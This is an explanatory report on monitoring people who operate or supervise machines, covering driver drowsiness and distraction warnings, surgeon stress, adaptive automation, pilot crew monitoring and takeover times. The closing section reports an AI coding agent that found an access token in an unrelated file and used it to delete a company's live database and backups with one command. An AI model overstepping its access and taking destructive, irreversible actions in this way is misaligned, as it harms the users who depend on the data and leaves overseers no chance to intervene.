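At the other extreme are microsleeps, episodes of sleep lasting up to several seconds. Long eye closure is not really a precursor of a microsleep, because by then the driver is already asleep. It can still come before the car leaves its lane, but often not by much. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second) with 0.9 metres between its side and the lane marking. If the driver falls asleep while the car is pointing one degree off course, it reaches the marking after

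**0.9 / (27.8 × sin 1°) ≈ 1.9 seconds**

An alarm that sounds after 1.5 seconds of eye closure would leave the driver 0.4 seconds to wake up and steer. If the car drifted at half a degree, it would take 3.7 seconds to reach the marking, leaving the driver 2.2 seconds. The alarm may therefore come too late for the microsleep that triggers it, but it can still prompt the driver to stop driving before the next one.

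### What European law requires

The parent law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), has required drowsiness warnings in new types of vehicle since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024. Vehicles with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour or less are exempt. The system must switch on above 70 kilometres an hour and warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska scale, although it may do so at level 7. Drivers can turn the warnings off, but they come back on the next time the car starts.

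Before selling a system, the manufacturer must test it with at least ten people. The system passes if it detects, on average, more than 40% of their drowsy episodes, or at least 35% in tests on open roads. A system can therefore pass even if it misses more than half of the episodes. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of the statistical range for sensitivity is above 20%.

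The scoring is generous in other ways too. A warning counts as correct if the person's previous or next rating is 7 or higher. Failing to warn at level 7 does not count as a miss, nor does failing to warn at level 8 if the next rating falls back to 7. The rules recommend muting the warnings during the tests so they do not wake people up. Muting makes sense for measuring detection, but it means the tests do not show whether a warning changes what drivers do.

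Manufacturers must try to minimise errors, but the European Commission sets no numerical limit on false alarms. An alarm that sounded every few minutes regardless of the driver's state would score perfectly on sensitivity, but drivers would switch it off. The Commission defends its modest targets by saying that the technology is immature and that drowsiness affects people differently.

A separate rule covers distraction, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). It has applied to new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirmed the 2026 date when it took effect.

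The European Commission's annexes to the regulation (2023) require a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour or more to warn a driver who looks down, for example at their lap or the centre console, for 3.5 seconds. From 20 up to 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is 6 seconds. Poor conditions, such as a partly hidden face, can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds.

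To test a system, testers ask a driver to look at a series of places such as their knees, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. The system fails if it misses the same place in the original test and in two repeat tests. The test can use a single driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard, but manufacturers must also supply evidence from a representative range of people. As with drowsiness warnings, there is no numerical limit on false alarms.

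The rule covers only some kinds of distraction. A driver could read a message in three-second glances, looking up properly between them, without triggering the required warning. Someone who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else would not trigger it either. The Commission plans to adopt requirements covering repeated glances and mental distraction by July 2027.

### Euro NCAP and the United States

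Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but they give manufacturers a reason to go beyond the law. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn up to two points, and that driver monitoring is worth 25 from 2026. The current criteria cover several driver states that EU law does not treat separately.

| Driver's state | EU requirement | Euro NCAP criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Warn at Karolinska level 8 (level 7 allowed) | Detect level 8 or an equivalent |
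| One long look away | Looking down for 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, or 6 s at 20 km/h or more | 3–4 s, including looks at mirrors, side windows and passengers |
| Repeated short looks away | None yet | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Microsleep | None separately | Eyes closed for 1–2 s |
| Sleep | None separately | Eyes closed for 3 s or more |
| Unresponsive driver | None | Eyes closed for 6 s or more, or no look back at the road within 3 s of a distraction warning |

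Euro NCAP also expects systems to work for people aged 16 to 80 of all skin tones, including those wearing face masks. If dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds. Manufacturers must report what share of real cases their systems detect.

False alarms can lower a car's score under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), even though it sets no fixed limit on them. Assessors drive each car on the road and can withhold points if a feature has serious problems with driver acceptance. A system that warns drivers for checking their mirrors could lose points this way.

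The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted a drowsiness regulation modelled on the EU's by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). It adopted a distraction regulation by the same vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

The United States is not part of the agreement behind these regulations and has no equivalent federal requirement. In 2021 Congress ordered the federal road safety agency to require new cars to have technology that detects or prevents impaired driving, mainly drunk driving. The agency missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

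### What warnings achieve

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with fleet drivers in Australia, part of the same research as the track study. Monash University's *Evaluation, Validation and Comparison of Fatigued Driving Monitoring Systems* puts the Australian Automobile Association's funding at about 1.1 million Australian dollars, so the money came from motorists' clubs, not from companies that sell the devices. The association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* says its programme selects universities and other organisations competitively to do independent research.

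NRMA reports that alarms from Optalert, an eye-based device, reduced critical drowsiness events by more than 50% and harsh braking by a similar amount. Alarms from Guardian were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. The cars' ordinary lane departure warnings made no difference to drowsiness or hazardous driving.

The braking results are important because they do not depend on eye measurements. If only the fatigue events had fallen, drivers might have learned to avoid triggering the camera. But hard braking is an indirect measure of safety, and the results NRMA lists do not include crashes.

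An older American trial was less encouraging. Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers*, analysed data from 102 truck drivers who covered 2.4 million miles. The trucks carried an early prototype that used a dashboard camera to estimate PERCLOS. Drivers who received warnings had lower PERCLOS scores than those who did not, but they did not sleep more or better. The two groups also did not differ significantly in safety-critical events, which included crashes, near-crashes and less serious conflicts.

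Many of the prototype's alerts had nothing to do with drowsiness. It sometimes registered a mirror check as closing eyes. It could not reliably detect the eyes of one driver who wore glasses, so the researchers left that driver out of the analysis. Drivers who disliked the system tended to receive fewer valid alerts, which suggests that they were reacting to its performance and not just to being monitored. Current cameras are probably much better, so this trial is better evidence of the effect of false alerts than of what a modern system can do.

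The warnings may have been useful even though there was no clear effect on safety-critical events. Serious crashes are so rare that even a trial this large would contain few of them. If drowsiness caused one serious crash every five million miles, for example, the expected number in the whole trial would be about 0.5. A fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show reliably that warnings had halved that rate.

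Vendors' own figures are harder to interpret. Work Truck's *Lytx Fleets Reduce Drowsy Driving by 39%* (2019) reports data from Lytx, which sells video monitoring to fleets. Over a year, its customers recorded 39% fewer drowsy driving events and 66% fewer cases of drivers falling asleep. These reductions are plausible given the Australian results, but a comparison over time does not separate the product's effect from other changes, such as new schedules or a different mix of drivers.

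All these results concern drowsiness. Distraction warnings became compulsory in all new EU cars only in July 2026, so it is too early to know how they have affected crash numbers.

### Drivers who carry on

A driver can hear a correct warning, understand it and still keep driving. In the American trial, instead of stopping after an alert, drivers often opened a window or talked on the phone, neither of which replaces sleep. Blanco and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes have nowhere safe to park, and that advice they cannot follow is likely to frustrate them. Seeing Machines, the company that makes Guardian, adds in *Managing fatigue in commercial transport operations* that truck drivers often face financial pressure to continue.

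The Australian drivers responded better. Although nobody had told them to manage their fatigue, those with Optalert alarms napped more often, and those with Guardian drank slightly more caffeine.

EU rules allow a drowsiness warning to intensify until the driver acknowledges it, and better driving can count as acknowledgement. This could stop the warning too early, because a loud sound may improve the driver's steering for a few minutes without reducing their need for sleep.

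Sending a warning to someone besides the driver can make it harder to ignore. Seeing Machines summarises an analysis of its system in the trucks of an Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015. At first, the cameras recorded fatigue events without warning anyone. In the next phase, drivers got a sound and a vibrating seat, and fatigue events fell by 66%. In the last phase, staff at Seeing Machines' monitoring centre also checked the video and alerted the freight company, which could phone the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. Fatigue events then fell to 94% below their original rate.

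The second step removed more than four-fifths of the events remaining after the first, so involving the company seems to matter a great deal. But the trial was not randomised, the vendor's staff decided which events counted, and other changes in how the company managed its drivers may have helped. The company also already had a strong safety programme, so less careful employers might see smaller gains.

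Some drivers welcome this kind of monitoring. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, truck drivers said that electronic records could help them resist managers who pushed them to break rest rules. Others may see it as surveillance. Trucking managers interviewed for the American study worried that employees would expect the company to use the data to punish or dismiss them. Private drivers have no dispatcher, so they would need another reason to stop.

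To earn full points from Euro NCAP, a car must trigger its collision warnings or automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is distracted or impaired. At 100 kilometres an hour, that gives the car an extra 5.6 metres to react. The car may also steer itself back into its lane sooner if it drifts.

This approach makes false alarms less of a problem. If a car makes these changes, Euro NCAP lets it stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver acknowledges the first one. The driver hears fewer warnings, but the more sensitive braking still protects them when they look away.

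If a driver stops responding altogether, the car can earn points for slowing to a safe stop, provided it begins no later than five seconds after the urgent warnings start. A car with a sleeping driver could leave its lane well before then, so it also needs to steer.

### When the car does some of the driving

Partial automation controls speed and steering but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. This weakens some of the signs described above, because when software steers, lane position reflects the software's performance rather than the driver's alertness. A monitor that relied only on steering could miss a sleeping driver, while a camera could still detect closed eyes.

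Drivers who have little to do may also become less attentive, as people did in the laboratory tasks with rare targets. They may need earlier warnings too, because they have to understand the situation before they can take over.

The rules deal with driving assistants mainly by requiring separate driver monitoring. EU law lets the normal distraction warning switch off while an assistant is active, but only if the assistant has its own suitable driver monitoring. Euro NCAP grades assistants under a separate protocol, *Assisted Driving*. A car that offers an assistant must score at least half marks there for both driver monitoring and how well it shares control before it can earn any driver-monitoring points in the main rating. Euro NCAP says this requirement is meant to prevent drivers from relying on the system too much.

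### Why driving suits warnings

Drowsiness usually builds up over many minutes, which gives a detector time to gather evidence and a driver time to find somewhere to stop. Its signs are also visible, so a camera can detect it without electrodes. Stopping to rest reduces the risk of every error a sleepy driver might make, so the detector does not need to predict which one. If the alarm is false, the driver usually loses only a few minutes.

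Distraction doesn't build up slowly as drowsiness does, but drivers can correct it in a moment. A driver who looks up from a phone can often still brake in time, and if they look up too late, the car may be able to brake automatically.

Not every driver has these advantages. Someone who sets out exhausted may be dangerously sleepy before a monitor has finished adjusting to their driving, and they will find few safe places to stop on a motorway without rest areas. Stopping is even harder in most other jobs. A pilot on final approach or a surgeon in the middle of an operation has to keep working, so a warning must lead to another change, such as help from a colleague.

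## Stress and overload in cockpits and operating theatres

Pilots and surgeons who cannot stop mid-task can still get help from a machine or a colleague. Engineers have tried to trigger automatic help by measuring stress and mental workload, but the readings are hard to interpret because useful effort and harmful strain change them in much the same way. A colleague who speaks up can catch errors that these sensors would miss.

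### What the signals measure

Many studies of surgeons measure stress through heart rate variability. The gap between heartbeats constantly lengthens and shortens a little, and under stress it becomes more regular. A common measure, RMSSD, uses the change from each gap to the next:

**RMSSD = √(average of the squared changes between successive gaps)**

If four successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 830, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the changes are 30, −40 and 20. Their squares average about 967, and the square root of that average, the RMSSD, is about 31 milliseconds. A second measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the gaps. A third, the LF/HF ratio, compares slow swings in the heart's rhythm, which take roughly 7 to 25 seconds, with faster ones that follow breathing. Researchers usually interpret a low RMSSD, a low SDNN or a high LF/HF ratio as a sign of stress.

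Surgeons' heart rate rises and their heart rate variability falls considerably while they operate. *Cardiac autonomic and cortisol stress responses to real operations in surgeons* compared two groups of eight surgeons with different levels of experience. Across both groups, heart rate averaged 91 beats a minute in the first hour of surgery, against 72.5 at baseline, and RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, fell from 39.7 to 24.6 milliseconds. Experience made no difference to these changes. An alarm set to a surgeon's resting level would therefore probably sound in most operations.

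Other signals have similar problems. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Skin conducts electricity better when stress makes people sweat, but heat has the same effect. In the EEG, difficult tasks tend to strengthen theta (a rhythm of about 4 to 7 cycles per second) at the front of the head and weaken alpha further back. But alpha rose before lapses in dull tasks, so a monitor that warned only of overload could miss a pilot who had too little to do.

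High stress readings often come when a surgeon most needs to concentrate. *Heart rate variability as a measure of mental stress in surgery* describes four neurosurgeons clipping aneurysms, which are weak bulges in brain arteries. Their heart rate peaked and its variability was lowest around the clipping, then both began to return to normal.

Different measures can also disagree about the same person. *Mental Stress Assessment and Clinical Application of Wearable Devices* compared two surgeons who removed prostates with a surgical robot. One had a higher heart rate, which alone would suggest more stress, but a better score on SDNN, the study's own stress index. That surgeon also worked faster, and their patients lost less blood.

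There is also no agreed level at which stress becomes dangerous. Almuhini, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, screened 1,821 papers and found only nine that met their criteria, with 74 participants in total. None of the nine set a standard for comparing surgeons of different ages or experience.

### Two studies of surgeons

Two studies that linked heart rate variability to the quality of surgery seem to contradict each other. *Acute mental stress and surgical performance* (Grantcharov, Boillat and colleagues, 2018) followed one surgeon at Stanford Hospital who wore a shirt with built-in heart sensors. An observer watched videos of 19 keyhole operations and counted an average of about 24 "events" in each. An event was anything that injured the patient or risked doing so, such as a small tear when an instrument slipped off the bowel.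 The researchers divided the operations into short intervals, ranked these by the surgeon's stress, and found more events in the most stressful ones.

In *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025), Awtry and colleagues studied a much larger group of surgeons at four university hospitals in Lyon, France. The surgeons wore chest monitors, and the researchers compared each reading with the same surgeon's usual level. Patients had fewer major complications when their surgeon was more stressed than usual at the start of the operation.

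| | Grantcharov and colleagues | Awtry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1 | 38 |
| Operations | 19, all for weight loss | 793, in seven specialties |
| Measure of stress | RMSSD and SDNN | LF/HF ratio |
| Time of measurement | Throughout, in intervals of 1, 2 and 5 minutes | First 5 minutes |
| Outcome | Events in the same interval | Major complications within 30 days |
| Result when stress was higher | 47–66% more events | 37% lower odds of a complication |

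The Lyon result is large enough to matter if it is real. Cardiovascular Business' *Heart surgeons may deliver better outcomes during stressful procedures* gives the overall rate of major complications as 18.2%. For a patient with that risk, 37% lower odds would mean a risk of about 12%. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 0.98, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. Deaths and long stays in intensive care also tended to be less common when stress was higher, but Healio's *Increased surgeon stress may improve surgeon performance, surgical outcomes* (2025) reports 14 deaths and 30 long stays, which are too few to be sure.

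Both results can be true because the studies addressed different questions. At Stanford, the stress readings and the events came from the same few minutes, so some of the stress may have been a reaction to an event. Grantcharov and colleagues think this is probably part of the explanation, and suggest that stress from one event could also cause further events. A difficult step might also cause both the stress and the events, just as clipping an aneurysm is both stressful and risky.

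The Lyon reading came from the first five minutes of surgery. *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon's Stress in the Operating Room*, a related French study, explains that this period shows the surgeon's state before complications or disruptions can affect it. The Lyon researchers also adjusted for the patient's health and the type of surgery. Their reading is therefore closer to a true precursor, but it preceded better results and might simply show that the surgeon was concentrating. Awtry and colleagues say it is unclear whether what matters is the change in heart rhythm or its cause.

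The amount of stress may matter too. Awtry and colleagues suggest that modest stress helps experienced surgeons, and that they saw too few extremely stressful operations to detect harm. In half of the Lyon operations, the LF/HF ratio was between 0.71 and 1.32 times the surgeon's own median, so many surgeons were fairly close to their usual state. This explanation is plausible, but experience can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because the Stanford surgeon was also fully qualified and performing planned operations.

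The Stanford study is weak evidence by itself. *The effects of stress on surgical performance*, a systematic review, rates it at high risk of bias because it involved only one surgeon. Even if its result applied to everyone, it would not make a good alarm, because an alarm that sounded during the most stressful third of the operation would still miss most of the events. The most stressful third of the one-minute intervals had about 56% more events than the least stressful third. If the middle third was halfway between, the most stressful third contained about 41% of the events, compared with the 33% expected if stress made no difference.

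A better test would compare stress just before an event with stress just after it, as Grantcharov and colleagues recommend. A British project that an ethics committee approved in July 2025 could help. According to the Health Research Authority's *SOS study*, researchers plan to record surgeons' heart rate variability, eye movements and instrument movements, and to identify which periods before or during an operation affect the patient's outcome.

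### Adaptive automation

A good enough workload signal can be used to control adaptive automation, in which a system takes on more or less of the work as the demands on the operator change. The trigger can be an event that designers expect to be demanding, a drop in the operator's performance, or a signal from the body. Body signals have the advantage of being available continuously, even when the task requires no action from the operator.

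Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested an EEG trigger on 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse. The students were finishing three years of training and used a realistic simulator. The system worked as follows:

1. Each student handled three minutes of light traffic and three minutes of heavy traffic. Software learned which features of that student's theta and alpha rhythms distinguished the two.
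2. During the test, the software analysed the EEG in two-second pieces and averaged the results over the last 30 seconds to get a workload index.
3. When the index rose above the student's own threshold, the radar screen changed to make the work easier. When the index fell below the threshold, the screen changed back.

The simplified screen showed only critical alerts and removed aircraft that would not cross the student's sector. It also highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision alerts more noticeable. The system never directed traffic. In an earlier experiment by Freeman and others, which Aricò and colleagues describe, automation went further and took over a whole tracking task in response to EEG readings.

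Each student completed one 15-minute scenario with this help and another without it. They responded faster with the help, after adjustment for the number of aircraft they handled, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The screen changed more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic, as it should.

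This is a promising result for such a small experiment, but it does not show that the EEG was necessary, because the comparison was with no help at all. A screen that simplified itself whenever the sector was busy might have worked just as well without electrodes. Randomly timed tones worked as well as triggered ones in Manly's attention experiments. Aricò and colleagues measured speed but did not report whether the students made fewer errors.

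A wrong trigger could do harm, because some of the help hid information. In the calibration data, the software distinguished light from heavy traffic with 75% accuracy on average. The 30-second average also makes the index slow to respond. This is acceptable when traffic builds up over several minutes, but a slip would be over long before the screen changed.

In 2016, Aricò and colleagues knew of no evidence from real workplaces. Later work has continued in the laboratory and has also looked at the opposite problem. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used this approach to keep controllers attentive when machines do most of the work. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, still describes a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload as a long-term possibility. Cars are further ahead.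 Using only a camera to monitor the driver, a car can already adapt to the driver's state by braking earlier when the driver is distracted.

### Colleagues as detectors

A second pilot can notice problems that an EEG cap cannot detect, such as a captain calmly following a plan that no longer fits the situation. The second pilot can also ask about the plan, and an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds.

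Airlines deliberately have one pilot fly while the other monitors the instruments and the first pilot's actions. Both learn crew resource management, a set of methods for using all the people and information available to a crew. Junior pilots learn to speak up when they think something is wrong, even if that means disagreeing with the captain. A pilot who is in doubt has enough reason to ask, even though many hesitant answers in the laboratory were right.

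In a common version of the two-challenge rule, a pilot who sees a dangerous deviation challenges the colleague who is flying. If two challenges bring no adequate response, the pilot treats that as a warning sign, assumes the colleague is incapacitated and takes control. A junior pilot therefore does not have to work out whether the captain is ill, distracted or just stubborn before acting. Some hospitals teach a similar rule, in which staff state a concern twice and then go to someone more senior.

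This protection was missing in many airline accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators considered the crew's actions a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was a cause of the accident.

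Crew members failed to challenge 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors (55%), compared with 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15%). A first officer can easily point out that a switch is in the wrong position, but telling a captain that a decision is wrong is harder because it can seem like a challenge to the captain's authority.

A failure to act is especially hard to challenge. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were omissions, and a typical omission by captains was continuing an approach they should have abandoned. There may be no single moment when the captain's inaction becomes an error, so the first officer can keep waiting a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act, until it is too late.

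The 84% rate of monitoring failure applies only to accidents, because a study of accidents leaves out flights that landed safely after a first officer caught an error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. This might suggest that first officers monitor less effectively than captains, but the NTSB had too few accidents with the first officer flying to draw that conclusion.

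The NTSB also could not tell how often a crew member had noticed the error and stayed silent. In one accident, the captain failed to work out how long the remaining fuel would last, and the first officer did not voice concern in time. Other studies leave the same uncertainty. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, cites a review of 24 accidents in which crews flew into or towards the ground without realising it, half of which involved crews who had not monitored properly. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that pilots had failed to apply crew resource management correctly in at least a third of the accidents they partly caused at major US airlines between 1983 and 1995.

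Failing to notice a problem and failing to speak up about it need different remedies. A clearer display helps someone who has not noticed the problem but does little for someone who is afraid to mention it. For pilots who notice an error but stay silent, the NTSB suggested simulator sessions in which the flying pilot makes an error on purpose, so that the other pilot has to practise challenging it.

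Sharing the work may also improve the captain's own decisions. The NTSB describes a NASA simulator experiment in which captains had to decide whether to shut down a faulty engine. They took longer to decide when they were flying the aircraft than when the first officer was.

### What is lost with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The main European study of this idea is *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which Dutch and German aerospace researchers carried out for EASA. It drew on a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments in which pilots spent up to about two and a half hours alone at the controls. Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently show that flying this way would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

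This does not show that it would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study could not judge how well those systems would replace a second pilot. EASA accepts the conclusion and wants new cockpit technology proven first in flights with two pilots. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and doubts that the new risks could ever be managed. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its concerns about fatigue, workload and incapacitation largely match the study's.

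The US aviation regulator ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly some Cessna business jets, of which there are about 1,250 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The change took effect on 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

The most direct loss when a pilot flies alone is the second pilot's check on slips, lapses and mistakes. In one simulator session, a lone pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. One case can't show how often this would happen, but a stress sensor would probably miss this kind of mistake. Rutten and colleagues expect software to check some predictable tasks, but they found nothing that could replace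 a colleague for every decision.

In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with individual times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. They could see odd inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour, and could ask whether something was wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

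Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who became ill at a random moment would then wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next check. Crew might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Sensors would need to work continuously without bothering the pilot. Rutten and colleagues rule out heart and brain recordings because they expect pilots to find them too intrusive. Cameras that track the eyelids are less intrusive, but they probably would not work in all lighting or through all sunglasses.

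Flying alone may also make these problems more likely. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while a single pilot was at the controls. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A second pilot who was awake could have talked to them or taken over.

The sleeping pilot can still help, but not immediately. After waking, people are often groggy and think less clearly, sometimes for up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the experiments found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and several thought it unrealistic in an emergency. Crews with a newly woken pilot handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. However, there were few participants, and the woken pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began.

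In the worst case, there is hardly any time to intervene. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues are not sure that a resting pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

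## How much time people need and how much automated action leaves

Like the resting pilot, people who supervise machines must work out what is happening before they can fix it. Drivers taking over from an automated car need about three seconds on average to start braking or steering. Supervisors of trading systems and AI agents often need much longer, because they may have to find the fault first. One coding agent deleted a company's database before anyone could realistically have stepped in. But lack of time is not always the problem. Staff at a stockbroker had 45 minutes to stop a faulty system, and a woman whose email agent went wrong spent about two minutes telling it to stop.

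### Taking over from an automated car

A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. In the timing condition, the first three steps make up the decision time and the last is the action time. Road safety researchers have measured the whole process more thoroughly than most. Their usual measure, takeover time, runs from when the car signals the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It leaves out the time the car needs to slow down or swerve.

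*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for drivers in different conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so part of this spread reflects how much time drivers had rather than how much they needed. Drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over.

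Comparisons within the same study show the effect of particular conditions more clearly.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
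| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The difference between the two kinds of second task is better supported. A driver reading from a fixed screen only has to look up, but one holding a phone also has to put it down and move their arms back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this change of posture took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

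A car still has to stop after the driver presses the brake. For a stationary obstacle on a straight road,

**warning distance needed = speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)**

At 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second), a driver with the average takeover time travels 76 metres before braking. If the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 55 metres to stop. The warning must come at least 131 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.7 seconds away at the original speed. If the driver is using a handheld phone, which adds 1.33 seconds, the distance rises to about 168 metres, or 6 seconds.

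Takeover systems need to allow for unusually slow responses, however, because these cause most collisions. If takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one takeover in 440 would last more than 7 seconds. The real proportion may be higher, because the published averages exclude drivers who never responded. Many participants also took over several times during an experiment and got faster with practice, which a driver whose car hands back control for the first time in a year has not had.

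### Ready to steer before understanding the road

Takeover time ends when a driver starts to act, which may be before they understand the traffic around them. Drivers can respond to a loud request with a simple, familiar movement, such as grabbing the wheel, without knowing whether the next lane is free. To find that out, they have to look around, judge the speed of other cars and predict what those cars will do next. In an urgent situation, they may have to steer before they have finished.

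A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of takeover experiments, also separates the speed of a takeover from its quality. It lists four main influences on takeover time: the time available, repeated practice, handheld tasks and silent failures, in which the automation gives no warning. It adds fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation only as influences on how well people control the car afterwards, so a tired driver might take the wheel on time and still drive badly.

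Zhang and colleagues discuss earlier reviews that reflect this need for extra time. One considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged 10 seconds adequate. Those figures are about 2.5 times and nearly 4 times the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure because their data cover average takeover times, while accidents depend on the extremes.

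Drivers also have advantages that other supervisors lack. They know which pedal stops the car and can usually see the hazard through the windscreen. An engineer may see only a number rising on a screen, with no indication of which program is responsible or how to stop it safely.

### Knight Capital and the fault nobody could find

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, describes how a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the company had not used since 2003.

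| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Technicians install the new code in stages, but one of them misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping when they are filled |
| Around the open | Senior staff see large, unexpected holdings building up in one account |
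| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians search for the cause and remove the new code from the other seven servers, which makes the problem worse |
| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops the orders |

By then, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average. Nobody could have stopped each trade, but when staff first noticed the problem, they could still have prevented most of the damage.

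The fault on the eighth server triggered emails up to an hour and a half before the market opened, which gave the staff who received them enough time to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in, so they missed the warning.

After the market opened, staff noticed the problem but couldn't understand it. The account they were watching held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show the limits that the positions were exceeding. Staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which was reasonable if that code was at fault. But the new code had kept the old Power Peg function switched off, so removing it activated Power Peg on those servers.

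The decision therefore took too long, and extra time alone would not have fixed this. With twice as long, the staff might have found the fault, but the system would have kept sending orders meanwhile. They needed a response that did not depend on a diagnosis, such as cutting the system off from the market. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

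### PocketOS and the single command

The loss of PocketOS's database came much closer to leaving no time to intervene. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent that destroyed the data was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor.

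| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April 2026 | The agent meets a login problem during routine work in a test environment |
| Before the deletion | It searches for an access token and finds one in an unrelated file |
| The deletion | It sends Railway one command, which deletes the live database and the backups stored with it |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane contacts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental businesses have customers at the counter and no record of their bookings |
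| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered it |

Crane reports that the command took nine seconds, more than three times the average takeover time for drivers. Someone watching could not have used that time to stop the deletion, because Railway's interface ran it immediately without asking for confirmation. They would have had to intervene before the agent sent the command.

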